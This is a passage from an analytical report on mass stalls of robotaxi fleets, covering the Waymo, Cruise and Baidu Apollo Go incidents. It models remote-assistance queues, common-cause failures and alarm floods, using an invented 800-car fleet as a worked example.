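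Evening traffic is a plausible reason for the jump. Drivers take turns less reliably at a four-way stop when long queues form on every side. A car that crossed an empty junction with dead signals at 2 PM without help might have needed help there three hours later, with people edging forward from all directions. More people were probably out on the last Saturday before Christmas, and more of them may have wanted robotaxis. The sun also set a few minutes before five, and it rained that evening. Waymo mentions congestion and erratic drivers in its filing, but not nightfall or rain, so we can only guess whether its software requests help more often on dark, wet streets.

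Poor mobile coverage is the other possible cause of the slow answers. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The filing five weeks later doesn't mention this and attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote centres altogether. That fits the evidence badly, because cars without a connection couldn't have sent the spike of requests that Waymo recorded. A weak connection fits better, since it would have made each request take longer to handle, which lengthens the queue just as extra requests do. Mobile masts often have batteries that last a few hours, so coverage could have got worse towards evening, but neither Waymo nor the city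 has produced evidence that it did.

Smith also speculates that the cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo may have managed its queue badly, making delays longer than a shortage of people alone would explain. The figures give the second idea some support. If every one of 7,000 crossings had produced a request that took an assistant 30 seconds, the work would have totalled about 58 hours, which the 70 agents Waymo says it has on duty worldwide could finish in about 50 minutes. All 7,000 requests would have had to arrive within a single hour to keep 58 agents busy at once, but the crossings were spread over the day, and by Waymo's account only some of them needed a request.

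If 70 agents had been available and had needed only seconds per answer, they should have been able to keep up, so some part of this estimate was probably wrong that night. Fewer agents may have been on duty in December than in February, when Waymo gave the figure, or only some of them may have been certified to answer this kind of question. Each answer may have taken minutes because the scene was chaotic or the video was poor. Cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction, or requested help with the jams as well as the signals. The cause matters to planners because hiring more agents is the obvious remedy for a staff shortage but a poor one for repeated or additional requests.

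Waymo has the data to settle this, but it hasn't published how many requests arrived each hour, how long they waited, how long each took to answer or how many assistants were working. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a conference on 9 January the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, claiming trade secrets. It disclosed the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives would not tell the supervisors how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or what the ratio of remote operators to vehicles was. Jain told them that the location of the assistants, some of whom work in the Philippines, "had no implications" for the outage, according to KQED. That may well be true, since the distance adds only a fraction of a second of delay, but nobody outside the company can check it without the waiting times.

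### An operational failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune within days of the blackout that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. On this view, each car did more or less what its designers intended when it stopped and requested help, and the fault lay in the size and management of the remote-help operation.

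Waymo replied that most of the trips under way were completed before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer Koopman's criticism, which was about the effect on people other than the riders. A trip counts as completed even if the car waited in the middle of a junction for 20 minutes, and the claim leaves out cars without passengers, which also block streets.

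Waymo's later statements partly support Koopman's view. By the end of January the company had set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which implies that no such alert warned its staff on 20 December. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, conceded at the March hearing that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He seems to have meant the company's communication with the city, since he went on to describe an open line for large events as the remedy.

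Software and operations are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase suggests, though. Waymo chose to have its cars ask for confirmation at dark signals, and kept that rule as the fleet grew to hundreds of cars in one city. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended the company's performance, thought the cars could have resolved the jams themselves if Waymo had let them cross without the check. He and Koopman agree that the confirmation process was the bottleneck, but differ about whether to increase its capacity or reduce the number of requests. Waymo has since mainly reduced requests, by telling cars about regional outages so that they don't need to ask.

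They also disagree with Waymo about how surprising the failure was. The company called the blackout a "novel challenge" in its filing, and for a fleet of this size it may have been. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", as Smart Cities Dive reported, and Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that California "loses power all the time". The critics have the stronger case. Waymo says that the confirmation check had worked in smaller outages, so it knew that dark signals produced requests, and it knew how many cars it had. It could have worked out from this that a large enough blackout could overwhelm the team, though not exactly when that would happen.

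No other fleet in the city provides a useful comparison. Elon Musk wrote that the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but those had human drivers on board. Zoox was running a small, invitation-only service, and Smart Cities Dive could not establish whether its vehicles had any trouble.

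## When vehicles lose contact: Cruise in San Francisco and Baidu in Wuhan

During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars could still reach the company's remote assistants, and their requests piled up in a queue. A mass stall can also begin when cars lose contact with the remote centre because the mobile network or the company's own central computers have failed. The assistants may then have an empty queue and be unable to see the cars that have stopped across the city.

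### Cruise in 2022

Cruise lost contact with its cars at least twice in six weeks. On the evening of 18 May 2022 it lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the riders in them, or open the system for steering stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars had been able to pull over by themselves, but according to the documents they were stopped in the street. Both accounts could be true of different cars, but Cruise didn't answer WIRED's questions about cars that had stopped in traffic.

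On 28 June nearly 60 cars stopped across the city over 90 minutes after losing contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them blocked one downtown junction for about two hours, until staff moved them manually, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). Six or seven employees came to clear them, the first after about 20 minutes, according to The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours*. Elsewhere in the city, several Cruise cars boxed in a driver named Calvin Hu, who got out by driving over the median kerb. A failed mobile mast would have affected only the cars near it, but losing a shared server can affect cars miles apart.

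An anonymous Cruise employee had written to the California Public Utilities Commission that May, alleging that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them. The two outages make the claim about lost contact more plausible, but they don't show how often it happened. California requires a company to certify that it has a two-way link with its driverless cars, and Bryant Walker Smith told WIRED that losing the link might violate Cruise's permits. Neither state regulator would say whether it did. Just over two weeks after the May outage, the Commission allowed Cruise to start charging for rides.

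### North Beach, August 2023

Cruise's best-known stall is the hardest to classify. On 10 August 2023 the Commission let Cruise and Waymo run paid services in San Francisco around the clock. The next night, a Friday, as many as ten Cruise cars stalled with their hazard lights on in the narrow streets of North Beach. Several more stalled miles away near Golden Gate Park, where the Outside Lands music festival was under way.

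Cruise first blamed "wireless connectivity issues". The police confirmed that the festival crowd had overloaded the mobile network, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). The newspaper also saw text messages in which a Cruise manager told Aaron Peskin, the city supervisor for North Beach, that poor coverage had limited the company's ability to reroute its cars remotely. Peskin said Cruise was considering building its own mobile network.

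KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that the company changed its account within five days. The company now said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for instructions from a remote assistant. More pedestrians then got in its way. Other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it, and all the cars drove on after about 15 minutes.

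Some of the evidence fits the second account better. A festival mostly loads nearby masts, so it is an unlikely reason for cars to lose contact several miles away. Cars that lose a signal should also stop wherever they are, but these were bunched in one or two streets, as they would be if the lead car were blocked. Valerie Jacobson, a visitor who watched the jam, told NBC Bay Area that one car had stopped at the top of the hill "for no apparent reason" and caused a huge backlog. She didn't mention any pedestrians, although they could have left before she arrived.

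But the interference story rests on Cruise's word, and Cruise had reasons to prefer it. It put the blame on a stranger and avoided the question of whether the company had kept the two-way link its permits required. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its assistants' guidance to several cars, without making clear how many of those were in North Beach. Peskin responded that the cause of the first stop mattered less than the fact that the assistants couldn't reach the cars in time to move them.

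A third possibility is that Cruise had too few agents free to help. According to SFist (2023), a social media account that follows the city's emergency radio claimed to have heard that all of Cruise's agents were busy and that North Beach would have to wait. If so, the jam had more in common with Waymo's blackout than with a lost connection. One unverified post about something overheard is weak evidence, but it would fit a night when many of Cruise's riders were festival-goers and crowds were slowing its cars near the park.

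Most likely, someone on foot stopped the first car and slow remote help kept it there. It is unclear whether the help was slow because of the network or because too few assistants were free. Near the park, Cruise blamed both the data lag and the crowds, and its field teams had to move several cars. Oreskovic (2023) reports in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* that a police officer there drove one stalled car out of the way but couldn't get control of the others, and the street had to close.

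Crashes, rather than stalls, ended Cruise's service in San Francisco. Days after the North Beach stall, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the company agreed to halve its fleet in the city, according to Fortune (2023). On 2 October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, the accident at the centre of *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024). California suspended the company's driverless permit later that month, and Cruise then took all its driverless cars off the road (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). The business has since closed, and the public record of the stalls consists mostly of leaks, company statements and eyewitness accounts.

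### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest reported stall of this kind happened in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, the biggest market for Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Police began receiving calls about stopped cars at about 8:57 PM, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Videos online showed other vehicles running into the back of some of them. Police reported no injuries.

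Nobody has said what share of the Wuhan fleet stopped. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), a Hong Kong report drawing on Bloomberg, gives about 400. If the officer's minimum is close to the true number of stalled cars, between a tenth and a quarter of the fleet stopped. The rest may have been parked or charging, or the fault may have affected only some of the cars on the road.

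Riders had very different experiences of the help system. A passenger surnamed Lu was stranded on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, and his calls from the car kept cutting off, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report. The car drove itself to the shoulder at around 10 PM, and he left at around 11, when police and a driver from Apollo Go arrived. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed what seems to be the same man and adds that the car moved only after the SOS system responded. According to HK01, he had been trapped for nearly two hours when the car moved, which would mean it stopped well before the first call to the police. The reporter may instead have counted the time until he left.

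Another rider pressed the SOS button after waiting ten minutes and reached a person in a little over ten seconds. That person blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the rider get out, according to an account relayed in 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the service's return. At least one car could still carry a voice call, though the call may have used a separate connection from the driving system.

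### What failed in Wuhan?

The police notice, issued early on 1 April, gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause of the stall but didn't identify the system. An automated message in Lu's car blamed a "network issue", and customer service told riders much the same. These explanations came from the company, but through a recording and a help desk, and "network" could mean the mobile network, the link to Baidu's servers or the servers themselves.

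Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and the central system was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software, because many cars stopped at the same time. This is good evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't establish that the communication link failed. The cars presumably run much the same software and use the same maps, so a faulty update could also stop many of them together. Apollo Go had suspended service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to 金融科技日报.

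A general failure of the mobile network seems unlikely, because riders used it that evening to call the police and post on social media. A failure in Baidu's central system, or in the connections to it, would explain both the network messages and the patchy help line. This is an inference, although some later Chinese coverage presents it as fact. For example, the commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) states that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped as a safety measure, but it cites no investigation.

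On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an inquiry. By 5 September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报, and no official finding appears to have come out since. The authorities did respond to the outage by halting new permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

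Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service for about four months. In early August it was taking bookings again in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). On 18 August it updated its rider terms to list network faults, interrupted communications and power failures as known risks that riders accept by booking. The terms imply that Baidu expects such failures to remain possible, but they don't describe what its cars will now do when one happens.

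### What a car can do without a link

A driverless car doesn't need a connection to drive, and Cruise said its cars could keep operating without remote support. But a car without a connection can't get guidance from remote staff, and its rider may not be able to call for help. The company also can't send it notice of a closed road or a command to return to the depot. Companies publish little about their rules for lost connections, but the usual design has four steps.

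1. The software notices the loss. The car and the remote centre exchange short messages continually, and when none has arrived for a set time, the software treats the link as lost. If that time is too short, cars stop for every tunnel. If it is too long, they drive further without anyone to help them.
2. The software decides whether to carry on. It can finish the trip, continue for a limited time or look for a place to stop at once. Another rider in Wuhan, a Ms Zhou, told reporters that her car displayed a fault warning and drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped on an elevated road. The Next Web's description of cars that "simply froze" therefore doesn't fit all of them.
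3. The software chooses where to stop. Pulling over takes a free space at the edge of the road and a safe path to it. A narrow street lined with parked cars may have no space, and on an elevated ring road the shoulder may be two lanes of fast traffic away. If the software finds no safe path in time, or has reason to doubt its own sensors or computers, it stops in the lane.
4. The car stays there. After an abnormal stop, the software may need a person's approval before it moves again, and that approval has to come over the missing link.

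The fourth step, which requires a person to check a stopped car before it restarts, can turn a short outage into a long blockage. The rule makes sense for a single car, since the software stopped because something was wrong. But in an outage, the rule holds every stopped car, including those that only lost their signal.

Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. Regulators in China are moving the same way. The commentary on the first hundred days describes a mandatory national standard, drafted by June 2026, that would require cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own software. A car that can do this reliably is much safer to leave on the road when it loses contact, but it still has nowhere to pull over on an elevated road with no shoulder.

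A company could also let its cars keep driving through the outage. In the invented fleet of 800 vehicles, each car needs help about once an hour on an ordinary day, at random times. If all 800 kept driving through a two-minute outage, about 26 would meet an exception they couldn't resolve. That number would rise to about 123 in a ten-minute outage and about 227 in a 20-minute outage. If every car stopped as soon as it lost contact, all 800 would be standing still from the start.

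Continuing to drive looks much better for a short outage, but the comparison leaves out where the cars stop. The 123 cars would be stuck wherever they met their problem, often in a lane, while many of the 800 might have found a kerb. The estimate also assumes that cars run into problems independently of one another, which won't hold if the same event has cut the power to the traffic lights. A reasonable rule for most places would be to drive on for a few minutes towards a known safe stopping place, and stop there if contact hasn't returned.

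### Why more assistants would not have helped

In a queue like Waymo's on the night of the blackout, adding remote assistants lets the service answer more cars per hour, but assistants can't help any cars when the link is down. Remote staff therefore wouldn't have prevented entrapment in Wuhan, although The Next Web suggests that having them available, as Waymo does, makes the difference between inconvenience and entrapment. Until contact returned, only people who could get to the cars, such as police officers and Apollo Go's own drivers, could help.

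Cruise's problem in 2023 may instead have been a slow link, where requests get through but the video arrives late or in pieces, so each request takes longer to handle. In the invented fleet, 15 assistants can keep up with 800 requests an hour only if the average request takes less than 67.5 seconds. It normally takes 45, so an extra 23 seconds per request is enough to make the team fall behind. More assistants would help, as long as the network can carry more video. If the cars are already competing for bandwidth, every new assistant who opens a video stream slows the others down.

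### When contact returns

Extra assistants become useful again once the link is back, because the stopped cars may all request help at once. Erlang's formulas don't describe such a batch arrival, since they assume that requests come one at a time, but a simple case can be worked out with division alone.

Suppose an outage has stopped 200 of the invented fleet's 800 cars, and each needs a 90-second check before it can move. An assistant has to look around the car, make sure nobody is standing in front of it or climbing out, and release it. The 200 checks add up to five hours of work, which takes 15 assistants 20 minutes.

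The first 15 cars get an assistant immediately, but the last few wait more than 19 minutes. The average wait is about nine minutes, compared with about one second for the same team on an ordinary day. If the outage lasted ten minutes, the last car will have stood in the road for about half an hour, even though the company's engineers could accurately report a ten-minute fault.

Twenty minutes is also the best case, possible only if the assistants have nothing else to do. If the other 600 cars kept driving, their 600 requests an hour would occupy 7.5 assistants on average. That would leave half the team's time for the batch, and the queue would take about 40 minutes to empty. The released cars would send new requests as they went back to work, so the total would be closer to 50 minutes. The order in which the assistants take the requests would change how long each car waits, but not the total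 time.

If all 800 cars had stopped, the checks would take 80 minutes even without any ordinary requests. Doubling the team to 30 would halve that if the extra people were already at their desks when the link came back. During the outage, a company could also call in staff and use each car's last known position to decide which ones to release first, starting with any at the head of a jam.

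## Listing the causes that vehicles share

A planner can list most causes of a mass stall in advance, because they are things the vehicles share. During San Francisco's blackout, the Waymo cars were running the same software and encountered the same dead traffic signals. The Cruise cars that stopped in June 2022 depended on one server.

Reliability engineers, who study how often machines and their backups break down, call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several parts fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. A spare pump protects a power station against a worn bearing, but a flood can disable both pumps. The five spare assistants in the invented fleet are a similar backup, and they are far too few if the whole fleet asks for help at once.

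### Following one vehicle through the day

The search starts with a single vehicle.

1. Follow it from the depot through a day of trips and back, and write down everything it depends on.
2. For each item, count the other vehicles that depend on it at the same moment. A junction may serve five of them, a mobile mast fifty and a central server all 800.
3. Work out what the software would do if the item failed, slowed down or supplied wrong information.
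4. Ask what else would fail at the same time. A power cut that darkens signals can also stop the depot's chargers and, some hours later, silence mobile masts.
5. Search the fleet's records for small versions of the same thing, such as six requests of one type within ten minutes.

A handbook for risk analysts at the NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, lists four "coupling factors" that expose similar parts to the same causes of failure: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. For vehicles, service conditions include streets and signals, and environment includes weather and crowds. Design covers the software and its rules. Maintenance covers the depots, where one crew could make the same mistake with the sensors of a hundred cars.

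The mobile network, the central computers and the remote team fall outside these headings and are closer to what the handbook calls support systems, which other equipment needs in order to work. According to the handbook, once a support system recovers, the equipment that depends on it may be recoverable too. Planners shouldn't count on this for vehicles, because a person may have to check each stopped car before it restarts.

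A shared digital map is another possible cause. Goodall says cars may use one to pass new details, such as the position of a construction barrier, to one another in near-real time. This usually helps, but one car's mistake, or a wrong closure from a road agency, could also reach the whole fleet within minutes. Goodall worries instead that governments might close areas on purpose by drawing a "digital fence" that no car will cross.

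The remote team also belongs on the list, though it is easy to overlook because it is meant to be the remedy. Its assistants may share a building, a login system and a set of instructions. If they serve several cities, those cities also share a queue, so a blackout in San Francisco can delay help for a car in Phoenix, where the power is still on.

The finished list can be checked against the emergency planning that Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for, which covers sudden changes in driving conditions, lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by the vehicles themselves, and whole populations that depend on the vehicles. The list also needs revising whenever the fleet enters a new city. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep meeting situations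 they have no set way to handle.

### How much a shared cause matters

The simplest way to put a number on a common cause is the beta-factor model. Write Q for the chance that one part fails, and β for the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. Then:

Q = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q

The first term is the part's own failures and the second is the shared ones. The model assumes that a shared cause takes out every part in the group at once. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts to start them:

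- If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01).
- If β is 0.1, both fail together about once in 925 attempts (0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001).

A small β therefore makes the backup about eleven times less reliable than it looks.

The effect on the invented fleet is larger and harder to see. Each vehicle asks for help once an hour. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a cause that affects the whole fleet, so β is 0.001. The daily averages a planner uses for staffing would stay the same, at 800 requests an hour and an offered load of ten. But about once every six weeks, all 800 vehicles would ask at the same moment, putting ten hours of work in the queue.

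Stalls rarely stop every car in a fleet. Even in Wuhan, only part of the fleet appears to have stopped. The NRC's plant models use a finer method, the alpha-factor model, in which analysts count past events by size. The share of events that involved exactly two parts is α₂, the share that involved exactly three is α₃, and so on. A fleet operator could do the same with its logs and get decent estimates for groups of two or five cars, but it would have almost no data on groups of 200.

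The nuclear industry makes up for the shortage of data on common-cause failures by pooling records. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database holds 341 such events from plants across the country between 1989 and 2021. Robotaxi companies have far fewer events to pool and don't share them. A planner can use the nuclear engineers' method of searching for shared causes, but any value of β (the fraction of failures that have a common cause) for a robotaxi fleet would be a guess.

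### The same rule in every car

Cars with identical software react alike to a dead traffic signal, so a cautious rule that makes one car ask for remote confirmation makes all of them ask within the same hour. Human drivers react in different ways, some waiting too long and others pushing through, and they don't ask for remote help. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, describes social media clips of several Waymo cars stopped at the same junctions.

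Such a rule can seem to cause little trouble for years, as Waymo's did. The trouble it causes in a bad hour depends on how many cars can meet the condition at once, which testing one car at a time won't reveal. So for each type of request the software can send, the planner should estimate how much of the fleet could send it within the same hour. An odd row of cones will affect the few cars that use that street, while stopped school buses appear all over a city at about eight in the morning, and dark traffic signals can affect almost every car on the road.

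Software updates add a second risk, because a faulty update reaches every car that installs it. Buying cars from two suppliers would reduce this risk but wouldn't remove the others. For example, both suppliers' cars would still meet the same dark traffic signals. The NRC's handbook makes the same point about diesel generators of different designs, which still tend to share an environment and maintenance practices.

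### One stopped car stops the next

Unlike failed pumps, stopped cars get in each other's way. Drivers behind a robotaxi stopped in a lane usually edge around it, sometimes over a solid line. A second robotaxi might not cross the line without help, so it stops and sends a request too. Smith says he has experienced this.

A rough calculation for the invented fleet shows when this matters. Suppose one of its cars comes down a certain street every five minutes and half of them can't get round a stopped car. On an ordinary day, a car that asks for help stands for about 46 seconds and has about an 8% chance of causing another exception. If answers take five minutes, each stopped car causes half an exception on average. Each newly stopped car can hold up others in the same way, so one original problem leads to an average of two requests in total. If answers take ten minutes, each stopped car causes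 one more exception on average, and the chain doesn't end by itself.

Slow answers therefore create more requests, which slow the answers further. Erlang's formulas leave out this effect. The calculation above overstates it a little, since the software may route later cars round a blocked street, and cars stuck behind the first may leave without an answer once it moves. But their requests are already in the queue by then, and an assistant may open several before finding that the cars no longer need help.

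### Six causes compared

The table applies the procedure to the invented fleet. The multiples are relative to an ordinary hour, which has 800 requests of 45 seconds each. Entries marked "J" are judgements, and the others follow from the nature of the cause or from a recorded incident.

| Cause | Number of requests | Time per request | Staff or links lost | Can remote help solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
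| Blackout | 2 to 5 times (J) | 1 to 2 times (J) | Links may weaken after some hours (J) | Yes for most cars, if answers come quickly (J) |
| Mobile network failure | Almost none at first, then up to one from every stopped car at once (J) | 2 times, for a check before restarting (J) | Links in the affected area | Not until the link returns |
| Central-system failure | The same, possibly across the whole fleet (J) | 2 times (J) | Links to all cars that use the system, and perhaps the assistants' screens | Not until the system returns |
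| Flood | 1.2 to 2 times (J) | 2 to 4 times (J) | Perhaps power and masts (J) | Only while the car still has a dry way out (J) |
| Festival | 1.2 to 1.5 times, mostly from one district (J) | 2 to 3 times (J) | Slow links near the crowd | Partly, but not if the street is full |
| Earthquake | Up to one from every car at once, then 5 times or more (J) | 3 times or more (J) | Links, power and any staff in the same region (J) | For few cars (J) |

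The multiples in both columns are all judgements, because no company has published its hourly requests during an emergency. The blackout range assumes that each car sends one to four requests an hour about dark signals, on top of its usual request. Waymo's cars crossed more than eight dark signals each on the day of the blackout, so the range is plausible if the software sends requests often. The blackout's effect on wireless links is still disputed, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* goes as far as reporting that 5G coverage died.

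In a flood, the time each request takes matters more than the number of requests. An assistant has to judge the water's depth from a video and find another route, and no answer will free a car that is already stuck. Even a few cars can cause trouble. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes traffic jams that November to several cars.

Festivals produce few extra requests across the fleet but can leave cars with nowhere to go. On 4 July 2026, crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures trapped Waymo cars after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some idled until their batteries ran flat, and *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that around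 a dozen cars were affected and that roadside crews and tow trucks cleared them. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a registry of incidents, says dozens. The lower figure may cover only the cars that needed removing. Flat batteries are also a shared cause, since similar cars in the same jam will run down at about the same time.

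The earthquake row is the least certain because it combines most of the others. Signals, masts and roads could fail within a minute, and a remote centre in the same region could also lose its staff. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman argues that a company that handled a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup centre would protect against the loss of staff but couldn't reach cars that had lost their links, so the table supports her proposal only in part.

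### Alarm floods

Process control, the running of refineries and chemical plants from a control room, has long dealt with surges in demands on operators. When a plant's operation is disrupted, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. Engineers call this an alarm flood. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* attributes the usual definition, more than ten alarms in ten minutes per operator, to the American standard ISA-18.2.

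The standard's wording is looser. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which reproduces definitions from ISA-18.2 and a British guide, describes a flood as an alarm rate "greater than the operator can effectively manage" and gives ten alarms in ten minutes only as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. OPC Foundation's *AlarmFlood*, a definition for industrial software, uses the same wording but gives no number.

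The best-known alarm flood came before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Two operators faced 275 alarms in nearly 11 minutes, or more than 120 per operator every ten minutes. HSE, the British safety regulator, says in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The displays also gave them no proper overview of the process. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, a failing that any fleet operator should recognise.

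The usual threshold for an alarm flood, ten alarms in ten minutes, doesn't suit remote assistance. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to take about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the effect, and warns other industries to set their own thresholds. An assistant in the invented fleet already gets about nine requests every ten minutes on an ordinary day. On the wet Friday evening, with 30% more requests, the assistants would be in a flood by this definition even though vehicles would wait only 11 seconds on average.

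The idea of a manageable rate does carry over, and the planner can calculate that rate. At 45 seconds per request, the invented team's limit is 200 requests in ten minutes, and at 90 seconds it is 100. Even those limits are optimistic. According to Chemical Engineering, operators may manage ten simple alarms in ten minutes, but not for many such periods in a row. Assistants may likewise confirm dark signals quickly for half an hour and then slow down.

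The practice of setting the threshold for ending a flood well below the threshold for starting one is also worth copying. If an operations centre cancels its alert as soon as requests fall back under the starting limit, hundreds of vehicles will still be waiting.

In an alarm flood, operators can't tell important alarms from duplicate or irrelevant ones, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*. Requests from ten cars at the same dark junction are similar, and one look at the junction could help an assistant answer them all. But the requests aren't true duplicates, because each car still has to cross and may meet different traffic when its turn comes. A plant operator can shelve a nuisance alarm for a while, but if an assistant shelves a request from a stopped car, the car stays in the road and the cars behind it start requesting help too.

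## Calculating what a surge does to the queue

In the invented fleet of 800 vehicles and 15 assistants, each car normally requests help once an hour, and each request takes 45 seconds to handle. Suppose a blackout makes each car request help every 15 minutes and doubles the handling time to 90 seconds. Both changes are towards the severe end of the ranges for a blackout in the table of shared causes.

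The 800 cars would start by sending about 53 requests a minute, and the 15 assistants can answer ten. Erlang's formulas don't cover a team with more work than it can do. A car that is already waiting sends no new requests, so the request rate would fall as the queue grew. If the rate stayed at 53 a minute, the queue would grow by 43 a minute and reach an impossible total of about 2,600 requests after an hour, more than three times the number of cars in the fleet.

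### A queue that the fleet's size limits

Factories have the same problem when a few mechanics look after many machines. A broken machine can't break again, so new breakdowns become rarer as more machines stand idle. Queueing theorists call this the machine-repair model, or the finite-source model because the requests come from a limited number of sources. *Developing a Dynamic Mobility Model for Backcasting Applications* (2025) applies it to shared automated vehicles, but there the vehicles serve requests from travellers. The request rate depends on how many travellers are already waiting or riding.

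For a fleet that needs remote help, let M be the number of cars, N the number of assistants, S the average handling time and T the average time a car drives between one answer and its next request. When n cars have stopped, only the other M − n can send a request, so requests arrive at a rate of (M − n) ÷ T instead of Erlang's fixed λ. As in Erlang's formulas, the number of stopped cars must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back. If p(n) is the share of time in which exactly n cars are stopped:

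(M − n + 1) ÷ T × p(n − 1) = (the smaller of n and N) ÷ S × p(n)

On an ordinary day, only about ten of the hypothetical fleet's 800 cars are stopped at once. That lowers the request rate by little more than 1%, so the waits are almost the same as Erlang C gives. The two models give clearly different waits when a large share of the fleet is stopped.

A planner can find the point where a team saturates without working out every p(n). A team that is always busy releases N ÷ S cars a minute. Each of them drives for T minutes on average, so the number driving settles at N × T ÷ S. Adding the N cars that have an assistant gives the largest fleet the team can keep up with:

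saturation point = N × (T ÷ S + 1)

This is the fan-out formula multiplied by the number of assistants. Cars beyond that number have to stand in the queue.

- On an ordinary day the invented team's saturation point is 15 × (60 ÷ 0.75 + 1), or 1,215 cars.
- In the blackout it is 15 × (15 ÷ 1.5 + 1), or 165 cars.

(The fan-out of 80 calculated earlier would give 1,200 on an ordinary day. It counted the 45 seconds of help as part of the hour, while T leaves them out.)

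In the hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, the assistants release ten cars a minute, and each drives for 15 minutes before it needs help again, so 150 cars are moving at any time. Another 15 are being helped, and the remaining 635 are waiting. Since the queue moves at ten cars a minute, each car waits about 64 minutes for 90 seconds of help.

Random variation makes little difference to this result. If handling times follow the exponential distribution that Erlang C uses, the number of cars driving varies around 150 with a standard deviation of about 12. The spread of handling times affected the wait a good deal on ordinary days, but a saturated team is never idle, so the averages determine nearly all of the result.

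### The first hour

The queue needs time to build up. In each minute of the invented blackout, about one in 15 of the cars still driving stops to ask for help, and the assistants send ten cars back onto the road. If D is the number driving, it changes by 10 − D ÷ 15 a minute. Starting from 800, the number driving after t minutes is:

D = 150 + 650 × e^(−t ÷ 15)

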